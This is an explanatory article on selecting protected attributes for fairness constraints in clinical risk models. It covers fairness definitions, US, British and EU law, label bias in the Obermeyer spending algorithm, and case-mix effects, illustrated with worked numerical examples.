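# Choosing protected attributes for fairness constraints in clinical models

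## What a fairness constraint does and where the protected attribute enters

A clinical prediction model uses recorded facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has or will develop a condition. Doctors use that probability to decide whom to treat, test or see first. Such models often work better for some kinds of patient than for others. One proposed remedy is a fairness constraint, a condition or penalty that developers add during or after training to make a chosen measure of the model's behaviour more equal across groups. The patient characteristic that defines the groups, such as ethnicity, age or insurance type, is called the protected attribute, or sometimes the sensitive attribute.

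QRISK3, a model of this kind in everyday use, estimates a person's chance of a first heart attack, stroke or related event over the next ten years. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, fitted it to the records of 7.89 million patients of English general practices, with separate equations for women and men. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, tells doctors to offer a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) to people who score 10% or more. People who score below 10% can still have the drug, but mostly by asking for it.

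A developer asked for a fair version of QRISK3 can't equalise anything until someone names the groups it should be fair between. These could be men and women, ethnic groups, the young and the old, or rich and poor districts, and each choice calls for different changes to the model. The groups could also be defined by characteristics other than those that usually come up in discussions of discrimination. For example, NICE warns that cardiovascular risk tools may underestimate risk in people with severe mental illness, people with autoimmune disorders and people on treatment for HIV.

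### One hundred patients

To define the basic terms, suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a predicted risk of a heart attack or stroke, either 5% or 20%. Doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is at or above the treatment threshold, which is 10%, so the model flags the patients at 20% and not those at 5%. The numbers in brackets are how many patients would have a heart attack or stroke if nobody took the drug.

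| Group | Patients | At 5% risk (events) | At 20% risk (events) | Base rate | Share flagged | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 80 (4) | 20 (4) | 8% | 20% | 50% | 17% |
| Under 60 | 65 | 60 (3) | 5 (1) | 6% | 8% | 25% | 7% |
| 60 and over | 35 | 20 (1) | 15 (3) | 11% | 43% | 75% | 39% |
| Women | 50 | 40 (2) | 10 (2) | 8% | 20% | 50% | 17% |
| Men | 50 | 40 (2) | 10 (2) | 8% | 20% | 50% | 17% |

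The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 8 patients in 100. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of those 8 whom the model flags, here 4 (50%). The false positive rate is the share of the other 92 whom it flags, here 16 (17%). Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. Of the 80 patients with a predicted risk of 5%, 4 (5%) have the outcome, and of the 20 with a predicted risk of 20%, 4 (20%) do. The model is therefore calibrated, and the same check works in every row of the table.

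The threshold comes from a judgement about the treatment. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported NICE's estimate that over ten years statins prevent heart disease or a stroke in about 20 of every 1,000 people who take them if their risk was 5%, about 40 if it was 10%, and about 70 if it was 20%. If the drug's harms are much the same for everybody, the threshold belongs at the level of risk where the benefit begins to outweigh them.

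The table's rows show no gap of any kind between women and men, so a team that picks sex as its protected attribute will find nothing to correct. With the same patients and the same scores, a team that picks age will find that the model misses three of the four younger patients who go on to have an event, but only one of the four older patients who do. This gap arises because more of the older patients have risks above 10%. It does not come from wrong risk estimates, since the model is calibrated in both age groups.

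### Three definitions of equal treatment

A constraint also needs a measure to equalise. A is the protected attribute, and a and b are two of its groups. Y = 1 means that a patient has the outcome, and Ŷ = 1 means that the model flags the patient. The bar in P(… | …) means "among patients for whom".

Demographic parity requires an equal share of patients flagged in every group, whatever their outcomes:

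P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equal opportunity requires equal sensitivity in every group and places no condition on false positives:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equalised odds requires equal sensitivity and also an equal false positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The last two come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which focused on loans and college admissions. There, Y = 1 was a good outcome, such as an applicant repaying a loan. In medicine Y = 1 is usually a bad outcome, but the same reasoning applies. The people who stand to gain most from being on the list should have the same chance of getting onto it.

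Hardt and colleagues proposed these measures because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A model can satisfy it by picking the right people in one group and more or less random people in another, as long as it picks the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect model whenever base rates differ. In the table, a model that flagged exactly the eight patients who will have an event would fail because it would flag 6% of the younger group and 11% of the older. Such differences are common in medicine. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a review of fairness definitions in health, gives the example of multiple sclerosis, which is more common in women, and reports that health researchers seldom use demographic parity for this reason.

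Equalised odds can conflict with calibration. In the table, the calibrated model has a sensitivity of 25% in one age group and 75% in the other when both have the same threshold. The numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues explain that when the outcome is more common in one group than another, a model cannot in general satisfy both calibration and error-rate criteria, so a team has to decide which it cares about.

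The clinical literature uses these terms loosely. The review *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) calls equal opportunity the stronger condition, although equal opportunity is the weaker one under the review's own formulas. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) defines equalised odds as an equal AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it. Two groups can have the same AUROC and still have quite different sensitivities at the threshold where doctors act.

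### Input, check and target

People who say that a model "uses ethnicity" may mean any of three things. The model may take ethnicity as an input when it calculates a patient's risk. Somebody may compare the model's performance across ethnic groups. Or developers may apply a fairness constraint, altering the model until some measure matches across those groups.

The standard vocabulary for protected attributes is unhelpful. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, a study of models that detect a disease of the heart muscle, describes a protected attribute as a characteristic that should not be the basis of a decision. This definition restricts a model's inputs, but the study used race and ethnicity to check the models. Applied literally, the definition would remove ethnicity from the inputs to QRISK3.

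*Evidence supporting the choice of a new cardiovascular risk equation for Australia* reports that QRISK3 has ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation among its inputs, while the older American Framingham equations have neither. In *Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease*, Tillin, Hughes and colleagues (2013) followed 1,866 white Europeans, 1,377 South Asians and 578 African Caribbeans in west London and evaluated Framingham and QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3, by ethnic group. Ethnicity was an input only to QRISK2, and neither score had a fairness constraint based on it.

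Checking a model for gaps between patient groups does not commit anyone to correcting them. Hoche and colleagues worked with an intensive-care model that raises an alarm when its score for imminent circulatory failure passes a threshold. They chose to compare patients by sex, age and reason for admission. They could not check ethnicity because the Swiss hospital data did not record it. They treat deciding which gaps to correct as a separate, later step because some gaps reflect biology. For those gaps, they advise caution in how the hospital uses the model.

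A fairness constraint can target an attribute that the model does not use as an input. Developers need to know each patient's group during training to measure the gap between groups, but they can leave the group out of the finished model's inputs. An attribute can also be both a target and an input. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) gave their models race, ethnicity, sex and age group as inputs and penalised differences across one of those attributes.

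Deleting the protected attribute from a model's inputs does not impose a fairness constraint, though assuming that it does is the most common mistake. Deletion does not equalise any particular measure across groups, and other variables often carry the same information, which Hardt and colleagues call "redundant encodings". Deletion can also make risk estimates less accurate. *Survival Benefits of Statins for Primary Prevention* used a British database with no record of ethnicity, so its QRISK2 calculations treated everybody as white. The paper notes that this understates the risk for people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background and overstates it for people of black Caribbean background.

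Keeping the protected attribute as an input does not equalise error rates either. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) describes a US diabetes model that included race and ethnicity as inputs and used a screening threshold of 1.5%. The model missed 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes.

### Where a constraint can act

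Developers can intervene at three points. They can change the data before training, for instance by giving more weight to patients from a group with few records or by sampling them more often. They can change the training itself by adding a penalty for unequal behaviour or by using adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict the protected attribute from the first. Or they can keep the trained model as it is and change the thresholds.

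Hardt and colleagues used the last approach. Their method works on any existing score and needs only the score, the outcome and the group. For equal opportunity, a separate threshold for each group is enough. Equalised odds is harder, because moving a threshold changes both sensitivity and the false positive rate, and there may be no pair of thresholds that equalises both across groups. In that case the method randomises some decisions, so patients in the same group with the same score can be treated differently. That may be tolerable for credit card applications, but it is hard to imagine a doctor explaining it to a patient. Group thresholds also require the clinic to know each patient's group when it makes the decision, which a penalty in training does not.

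The penalty has a general form, which Pfohl and colleagues write in essentially this way:

minimise: average prediction loss + λ × R

The prediction loss measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the actual outcomes. It is large, for example, when the model gives a 5% chance of stroke to a patient who then has one. R measures how far the model is from meeting the fairness condition, and is zero when the condition holds. The developers set the weight λ (lambda), which determines how much R counts relative to the prediction loss.

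One simple R for equal opportunity is the sum of squared differences between each group's average predicted risk and the overall average, counting only patients who had the outcome. In the table, the eight patients who had the outcome have an average predicted risk of 12.5%. The four younger ones average 8.75% and the four older ones 16.25%, so R is 0.0375² + 0.0375², or about 0.0028. If the groups are defined by sex instead of age, R is exactly zero. Equal averages don't guarantee equal sensitivity at the 10% threshold, so Pfohl and colleagues also tested penalties that compare the full distribution of predictions in each group. If these distributions match among patients with the outcome, sensitivity is equal at every threshold.

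At λ = 0 the result is the ordinary model. As λ rises, the best solution shifts towards models with a smaller gap and a larger prediction loss. A model can always reach perfect equality simply by giving every patient the same score.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, trained a model for statin decisions on American insurance claims and penalised violations of equalised odds across race, ethnicity and sex. As the penalty's weight λ rose, the gaps in error rates closed, but the AUROC fell in every group. A light penalty slightly improved calibration because the unpenalised model had overestimated risk. A heavy penalty pushed predictions towards the base rate, making them too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. The net benefit of treatment (its benefits minus its harms,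 on one scale) then dropped for every group. Most of that loss came from poor calibration, and adjusting the thresholds could recover part of it. The study assumes that the data record outcomes equally well in all groups, a strong assumption in medicine.

The earlier experiments by Pfohl and colleagues covered 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute, with ten values of λ from 0.001 to 10. With few exceptions, penalties for equalised odds or equal opportunity lowered performance within every group. But in a model of readmission to a Stanford hospital, a demographic parity penalty across ethnic groups raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. In the same hospital's data, an equal opportunity penalty across the sexes slightly widened the gap.

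The formula is the same whatever A stands for, so a programmer can replace ethnicity with age or insurance type by changing one column name. Pfohl and colleagues object that this treats attributes as "abstract, interchangeable constructs". In their view, differences by race mostly reflect structural racism, whereas differences by sex may partly reflect physiology. The problem is sharper with age. Older people have more heart attacks, so closing the gap in the table would mean treating more low-risk younger patients, fewer high-risk older patients, or both. Insurance type is not a property of the patient's body. The same penalty can therefore correct a wrong in one case and withhold useful treatment in another, and whoever chooses A needs to know which it will do to their patients.

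## Listing the candidate attributes from law, known disparities and recorded data

The first step in choosing a protected attribute is to list every patient characteristic that might justify a constraint, before rejecting any of them. A team that works from habit will write down ethnicity, sex and age, and may miss the characteristic that matters most for the disease. Candidates can come from discrimination law, research on the disease and the patient record, but a team cannot compare groups that the record does not distinguish.

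### What researchers choose

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, counted the attributes that researchers study. They searched five databases up to September 2024, found 11,133 papers and included 467. Race or ethnicity appeared in 55.9% of these, sex or gender in 51.6% and age in 30.2%, and many papers looked at more than one attribute. Socioeconomic status came next, followed by skin tone, location, health conditions, language, the treating hospital and education. A few papers looked at weight and height, marital status or the clinician's experience. Religion, sexual orientation and eye colour had one paper each.

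These figures reflect research habits. Every study in the review used retrospective data, and Liu and colleagues criticize many technical papers for picking a dataset and some attributes to demonstrate a method without clearly justifying how they handle those attributes. The review uses the term "bias-relevant attributes" instead of "protected attributes" because a model can perform worse for some patients based on attributes that no law mentions, such as which hospital they attend.

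Developers of widely used models often have no list of candidate attributes. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) examined 45 highly cited papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19. Some compared accuracy between sexes or races, but none reported a fairness metric such as equal opportunity.

### What American law covers

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every American hospital. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025), the ban extends to any combination of these characteristics, and its provision on decision support tools took effect on 1 May 2025. These tools include non-software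 ones, such as a flowchart used for triage, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reprints the provision as it stood in February 2026. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of the six characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Because this duty depends on a model's inputs, it covers any model that uses age, as most clinical models do. A search for race-based tools may miss a model that doesn't use race as an input, even if that model works much worse for Black patients. The general ban on discrimination still applies to that model, but a hospital that builds its list only from model inputs could easily overlook the problem.

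The US government has narrowed the surrounding rules since 2025, in ways that affect the list differently:

- **Gender identity.** HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, reports that a federal court struck down the parts of the Section 1557 regulations that treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. The court ruled in October 2025. The other provisions remain in force.
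- **Unequal effects by race.** Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. In July 2026 HHS removed "disparate impact" from its Title VI regulations, which had prohibited some practices with unequal effects even where nobody intended to discriminate. The department will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent.
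- **Information from vendors.** Since January 2025, certified health record software that offered a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about it, including its intended population, training data and performance, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes. A rule known as HTI-5 ends that requirement. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, sets its main effective date 60 days after publication, which is 27 December 2026.

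The Title VI change could affect the fairness constraint itself. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, reports that HHS also deleted a provision that let funded organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were serving badly. A separate treatment threshold for each racial group looks a lot like special consideration, and HHS gave "racial balancing" as one reason for the change. A hospital considering such thresholds needs legal advice first. Comparing a model's performance by race is different, and the department's announcement does not forbid it. LeadingAge adds that the change is limited to Title VI.

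It is less clear how actively the government will enforce what remains. Shortly before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology noted that HHS had reorganised and had taken down several online compliance resources. Hospitals that buy models will also have to request more information themselves after HTI-5. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) includes sample contract clauses among its tools for hospital leaders.

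### British and European law

The protected characteristics in the Equality Act 2010, which applies in Great Britain, are age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Race includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins. In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that "sex" in the Act means biological sex. The Act also prohibits indirect discrimination, where a practice that applies to everybody puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it. This means a hospital can break the law by using a model that was not designed to treat groups differently.

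EU data protection law makes it harder to check models for bias because organisations may use "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, only on limited grounds. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems, which include emergency patient triage systems, use such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

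The high-risk rules on triage systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them and extending the permission for bias checks to other AI systems, so a team should confirm which version applies before relying on Article 10.

| Attribute | US: Section 1557 | Britain: Equality Act, for health services | EU: special category of data |
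|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes, with exceptions | Adults only, with exceptions | No |
| Disability | Yes | Yes | Yes, as health data |
| Religion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Marital status | Only as a form of sex discrimination | No | No |
| Insurance type | No | No | No |

The EU column concerns permission to use the data, and an attribute marked "no" is easier to check. Age and sex are still personal data, but a European team does not need the Article 10 exception to compare a model's performance across them.

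Age has weaker protection than race in all three systems. Section 1557 takes its age ban from the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, which permits age distinctions that a programme reasonably needs for its normal operation. In Britain, the Equality Act lets a service treat adults differently because of age if this is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, but it has no such general defence for direct race discrimination. Its age rules for services do not protect children, so they do not cover a model that works worse for toddlers than for teenagers. EU directives prohibit race discrimination in healthcare, but their ban on age discrimination covers only employment and training. These exceptions make sense in medicine, where age often changes both the risk of disease and the benefit of treatment. Because of them, knowing that age is on a legal list is little help in deciding whether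 to equalise anything across age groups.

No law in the table protects insurance type. Section 1557 does not require American hospitals to look for models that use insurance type as an input, and a model that works badly for uninsured patients does not break the law for that reason alone. Insurance can still matter legally when it overlaps with a protected attribute. For example, Medicare overlaps with age because it is a federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The lack of protection also gives a hospital more freedom to act, because arranging extra checks for uninsured patients does not sort anyone by race.

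British hospital records seldom contain a comparable field because the NHS doesn't bill most patients. The nearest equivalent is neighbourhood deprivation. The Equality Act doesn't protect this either, although it does require certain public bodies in Scotland and Wales to consider socioeconomic disadvantage in strategic decisions.

### Disparities in the disease itself

The legal list of protected attributes is the same for a skin cancer model and a liver transplant model, but the groups at risk of poor care differ. To find these groups, a team can look for evidence of unequal treatment or measurement at each stage of care: who reaches a doctor, what the instruments record, who gets treatment and who recovers.

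The MELD score, which ranks patients waiting for a liver transplant by urgency, shows how a disparity can start with a measurement. The score uses creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Liu and colleagues explain that women typically have less creatinine than men, so treating the same level as equivalent in both sexes underestimates kidney trouble in women and lowers their chance of a transplant. In 2023, the US transplant system adopted a version that adds points for women. A developer who knew this history would list sex as a candidate attribute for any model that uses creatinine, even one unrelated to the liver.

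Sometimes the evidence supports using an attribute that is similar to a familiar one but distinct from it. Liu and colleagues give the example of algorithms for pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through a finger clip. These algorithms are less accurate for people with darker skin, so the relevant attribute is skin tone. Ethnicity is a poor substitute because people in the same ethnic group can have very different skin tones. Skin tone also matters in dermatology, where training data contain too few images of dark skin. Studies of infectious disease often use location as the attribute, and studies of cancer often use the treating hospital.

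Evidence of a disparity is enough to put an attribute on the list, but it does not justify a constraint. Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2021), in *MIMIC-IF*, found that Black and Hispanic patients in a Boston hospital's intensive care unit were less likely to receive ventilation, and received it for less time on average. They warn that other differences between the patients could explain this. Ethnicity belongs on the candidate list for a model trained on that hospital's data, but the team building the model would still have to find out whether the gap reflects worse care, different illnesses or both.

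### What the record holds

The same study also shows how a list of attributes can come from the data already recorded. Meng and colleagues tested models that predict death in hospital and used five protected attributes: ethnicity, gender, marital status, age and insurance type. They called these "commonly used" and said they were following earlier work on fairness. Following earlier work is a reasonable way to make results comparable, but it does not explain why a model of death in intensive care should behave alike for married and single patients.

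The data came from MIMIC-IV, a large public dataset. Public datasets are popular because researchers can use them without negotiating with a hospital, and 66% of the papers in the review by Liu and colleagues used only public datasets. The attributes studied therefore depend on what someone chose to record. The eight papers that used a well-known public heart disease dataset examined only age and sex, while papers using MIMIC could also examine language, education and marital status. Insurance type is easy to find in American records because hospitals need it for billing. Once one paper has used a column, later papers have a precedent, and the column can come to look like a standard choice.

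Missing data can shorten the list of candidate attributes. Of the 45 papers in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, 29 modelled the general population, and 15 of those did not include race or ethnicity. In one COVID-19 paper, all patients were assumed to be white. Even in a cardiovascular study by Hippisley-Cox and colleagues with more than nine million records, over 85% of the patients had either reported that they were white or not reported their ethnicity.

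The QRISK3 calculator combines white patients and patients with no recorded ethnicity in one option, "White or not stated". If the two groups differ, a comparison with the merged group will be wrong for both. Other categories also hide differences, as when "Asian" combines people of Indian and Chinese descent. Many papers also use race and ethnicity, or sex and gender, interchangeably. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* adds that US data mostly record race, while many European countries record ethnicity or nationality. A constraint written for one country's categories may therefore have no direct equivalent in another's.

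It also matters who filled in the form. When patients describe their own ethnicity, the record shows how they identify. When a clinician or receptionist decides by looking at them, it shows how they appeared to somebody else, and the two can disagree. Such errors can hide a gap. Suppose 1,000 patients have the outcome, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, and the model's sensitivity is 80% in A and 60% in B. Staff record 50 patients from each group as belonging to the other, and these mistakes have nothing to do with whether the model flags the patient. The sensitivities calculated from the record are then:

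Recorded A: (750 × 80% + 50 × 60%) / 800 = 79%

Recorded B: (150 × 60% + 50 × 80%) / 200 = 65%

The true gap is 20 percentage points, but the team sees only about 14. If it investigates only gaps above 15 points, it will wrongly drop ethnicity from the list. Mistakes that do depend on how ill a patient is or how often they visit could make the recorded gap too small or too large.

Small groups give imprecise estimates even when every entry is correct. If 20 patients in a group have the outcome and the model flags 15 of them, its sensitivity is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. With 500 such patients and the same sensitivity, the interval runs from about 71% to 79%. Combining small groups narrows the interval, but the combined figure may hide poor performance in one of them.

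The team should keep an attribute on the candidate list despite these problems. It should record that it can't yet check the attribute, and decide whether to collect better data, use a proxy (a recorded variable that stands in for the missing one) or accept the gap in its knowledge. If the team removes the attribute, a later reader can't tell whether the team found no problem or never checked.

### A list for one emergency department

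Suppose an American hospital wants a model that estimates, when a patient arrives in the emergency department, the probability of death or admission to intensive care within 48 hours. Nurses will see the flagged patients first. The inputs are age, sex, the main complaint and vital signs, including a pulse oximeter reading. The hospital and its records are invented, but a first list might look like this:

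| Candidate | Reason to consider it | State of the record | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Section 1557; a model input; strongly related to risk | Complete | Keep |
| Sex | Section 1557; a model input | Complete, but some entries may give gender | Keep and clarify the field |
| Race and ethnicity | Section 1557; past differences in intensive care may affect the outcome data | 12% missing; staff guessed some entries | Keep and check a sample against patients' own answers |
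| Skin tone | The oximeter may be less accurate on darker skin | Absent | Keep and measure it in a sample |
| Preferred language | Nurses rely on what the patient can explain | Present only if staff booked an interpreter | Keep and ask every patient |
| Disability, including severe mental illness | Section 1557; staff may mistake physical symptoms for psychiatric ones | Scattered through old diagnoses; absent for new patients | Keep and examine specific conditions separately |
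| Pregnancy | It changes normal heart rate and blood pressure | Incomplete, with few patients | Keep, but expect wide uncertainty |
| Insurance type | It may affect earlier care and decisions about admission | Complete, but can change after arrival | Keep, though Section 1557 does not require it |
| Marital status | Nobody on the team can give one | Complete | Drop |

The team drops marital status, although it would be among the easiest of these attributes to analyse. It keeps skin tone, which can't be analysed with the hospital's existing data, because a falsely reassuring oxygen reading could leave a seriously ill patient in the waiting room. To check whether the oximeter gives such readings, staff could measure skin tone in a few hundred consenting patients who are already having arterial blood tests, and compare their oximeter readings with the blood results.

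## Finding out why the groups differ

For each attribute on its list, a team next needs to find out why the groups differ. The same gap in sensitivity can come from biology, poverty, trouble getting an appointment or doctors' mistaken diagnoses, and equalising sensitivity makes sense for only some of these causes.

### Four explanations

An attribute may alter the risk of the disease or the effect of the treatment. *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2023) reports that men have a higher risk of non-small-cell lung cancer than women. If that difference is real, a good model will flag more men, so demographic parity would be the wrong aim. A difference in treatment effect changes the risk threshold at which treatment is appropriate. If statins worked half as well in some group, its members would need a risk of about 20% to benefit as much as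 other people do at 10%.

An attribute may also stand for the conditions in which people live. Type 2 diabetes is more common among Black Americans than white Americans, probably because of socioeconomic disadvantage, according to *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that several simple diabetes scores seem to underestimate risk for Black people, probably because they include no social or economic information. The extra risk is just as real as a genetic risk would be, and these patients need testing now. The team should correct the estimate by adding measures of deprivation or, if those are unavailable, ethnicity, and should be wary of any constraint that pushes the two groups' predictions together.

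Sometimes the attribute affects access to care. In Singapore, breast cancer outcomes were worse for Malay women than for other ethnic groups. Liu and colleagues describe how researchers traced this to late diagnosis, because Malay women were more hesitant, for cultural reasons, to seek examination and treatment. A model that predicts survival after diagnosis would therefore be correct to predict lower survival for them. Raising the prediction would not lead to earlier diagnosis, and it would hide the evidence for an outreach programme.

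Poor access also affects a model's inputs. Someone who seldom sees a doctor has few recorded diagnoses and so looks healthy in the data. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) found in a theoretical analysis that errors of this kind generally disrupt demographic parity, equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates. A team with this problem would do better to improve the measurements than to add a constraint.

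Finally, the attribute may distort the recorded outcome, which is label bias. American doctors have underdiagnosed postpartum depression among minority women on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. A model trained on those records will underestimate these women's risk. By contrast, Kashyap and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians overdiagnose schizophrenia in Black patients because they interpret mood symptoms differently. In both cases, the team should try to correct the outcome before it considers equalising anything across groups.

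Several of these explanations can apply to the same attribute. Men make up only 4–22% of patients diagnosed with lupus, an autoimmune disease, and much of that difference is real. But in an experiment that Kashyap and colleagues cite, clinicians were less likely to diagnose lupus in a man than in a woman with identical symptoms. Suppose a hospital's records show 90 women and 10 men with lupus, and its doctors diagnosed every woman who had the disease but only two-thirds of the men. Then 15 men actually had lupus. A team would leave five of them undiagnosed if it attributed the whole gap to biology, and would send many healthy men for tests if it attributed the whole gap to prejudice.

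### Predicting spending in place of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) describe the best-known example of label bias in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for this help if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

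The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical spending. Race was not an input. The score was well calibrated for spending among both Black and white patients. At the median score, the next year's spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, it was $35,541 and $34,059.

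The same score was badly skewed as a measure of illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

Both results can be true because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons that include transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. The label bias therefore resulted from living conditions and access to care.

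To measure the effect, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses from the year being predicted, which no real model could know in advance. As a more practical test, the researchers trained new models on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The change had little downside in other respects, since the patients whom the illness model ranked highest still accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. Diagnoses also depend on seeing a doctor, so even the illness model may have understated the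 needs of Black patients.

Doctors corrected only a little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The hypothetical emergency department model has a milder form of the same weakness. It predicts death or admission to intensive care, and staff decide whom to admit. If they admit uninsured patients less readily, some very sick people will appear in the data as having done well.

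### Equalising against a biased label

A fairness constraint cannot repair a label like spending, because the constraint uses that label to measure the gap. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients, 20 of them seriously ill. All 20 in group A later have high spending, but only 10 in group B do, because the other 10 rarely get to see a specialist. A model trained to predict high spending finds 80% of the high spenders in each group and flags nobody else.

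| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 20 | 20 |
| High spending | 20 | 10 |
| Flagged | 16 | 8 |
| Sensitivity for high spending | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate for high spending | 0% | 0% |
| Sensitivity for serious illness | 80% | 40% |

The model satisfies equalised odds exactly, but it misses 12 of the 20 ill patients in group B and only 4 in group A. Enforcing the constraint would change nothing, and an audit that uses the same label would show no gap.

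A constraint can work better if the errors in the label are random. Suppose doctors diagnose all 20 ill patients in group A and a random 10 of the 20 in group B, so that the undiagnosed patients look just like the diagnosed ones. An ideal model flags all 20 in each group. Measured against the diagnoses, its sensitivity is 100% in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity. But its false positive rate is zero in group A and 10/90, or 11%, in group B, so it violates equalised odds, even though the ten false positives are ill patients whom doctors missed. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves more generally that, under stated conditions, training with equal opportunity recovers the best model from data with this kind of label bias, while training with equalised odds does not. The proof does not cover the spending example, because the patients with low spending also have thinner records,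 which lead the model to classify them wrongly as healthy.

False diagnoses have the opposite effect. If doctors diagnose healthy people in one group at random, the errors distort a condition on sensitivity but not one on false positive rates. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* finds that demographic parity is robust to errors in either direction, which is expected because it ignores the outcome. That robustness is a poor reason to adopt it where one group really is more ill. The team has to know which way the errors run, and whether they are random, before it can choose a measure, and with that knowledge it can often correct the label instead.

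Checking the outcome for label bias may also be a better use of time than collecting more records. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), label bias harmed fairness considerably more than a shortage of data on the disadvantaged group did. It markedly affected sensitivity for that group, and even weak bias could do sizable damage.

### Differences in case mix

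A performance gap can appear even when the label is right and the model is as accurate as possible, because the groups contain different mixtures of patients, which epidemiologists call the case mix. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analysed six ways in which groups could differ, such as in their risk factors, how common the disease is or how it presents. The best possible model does not guarantee equal performance in any of the six. It satisfies equalised odds automatically in only one, where the disease looks the same in every group, only its frequency differs, and the model does not use the group as an input.

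They propose comparing each group with a weighted version of the whole population that has the same case mix:

unexplained gap = performance in the group − performance in the whole population, weighted to the group's case mix

Among the hundred patients in the first section, the model's sensitivity was 25% in people under 60 and 75% in older people. The younger group has 60 patients at 5% risk and 5 at 20% risk. Weighting the whole population to match that mix gives 3 events among the patients at 5% and 1 among those at 20%. The model flags only the patients at 20%, so it catches one event in four. The weighted sensitivity is therefore 25%, the same as in the younger group, and the unexplained gap is zero. The same calculation for the older group gives 75%, so case mix accounts for the entire difference.

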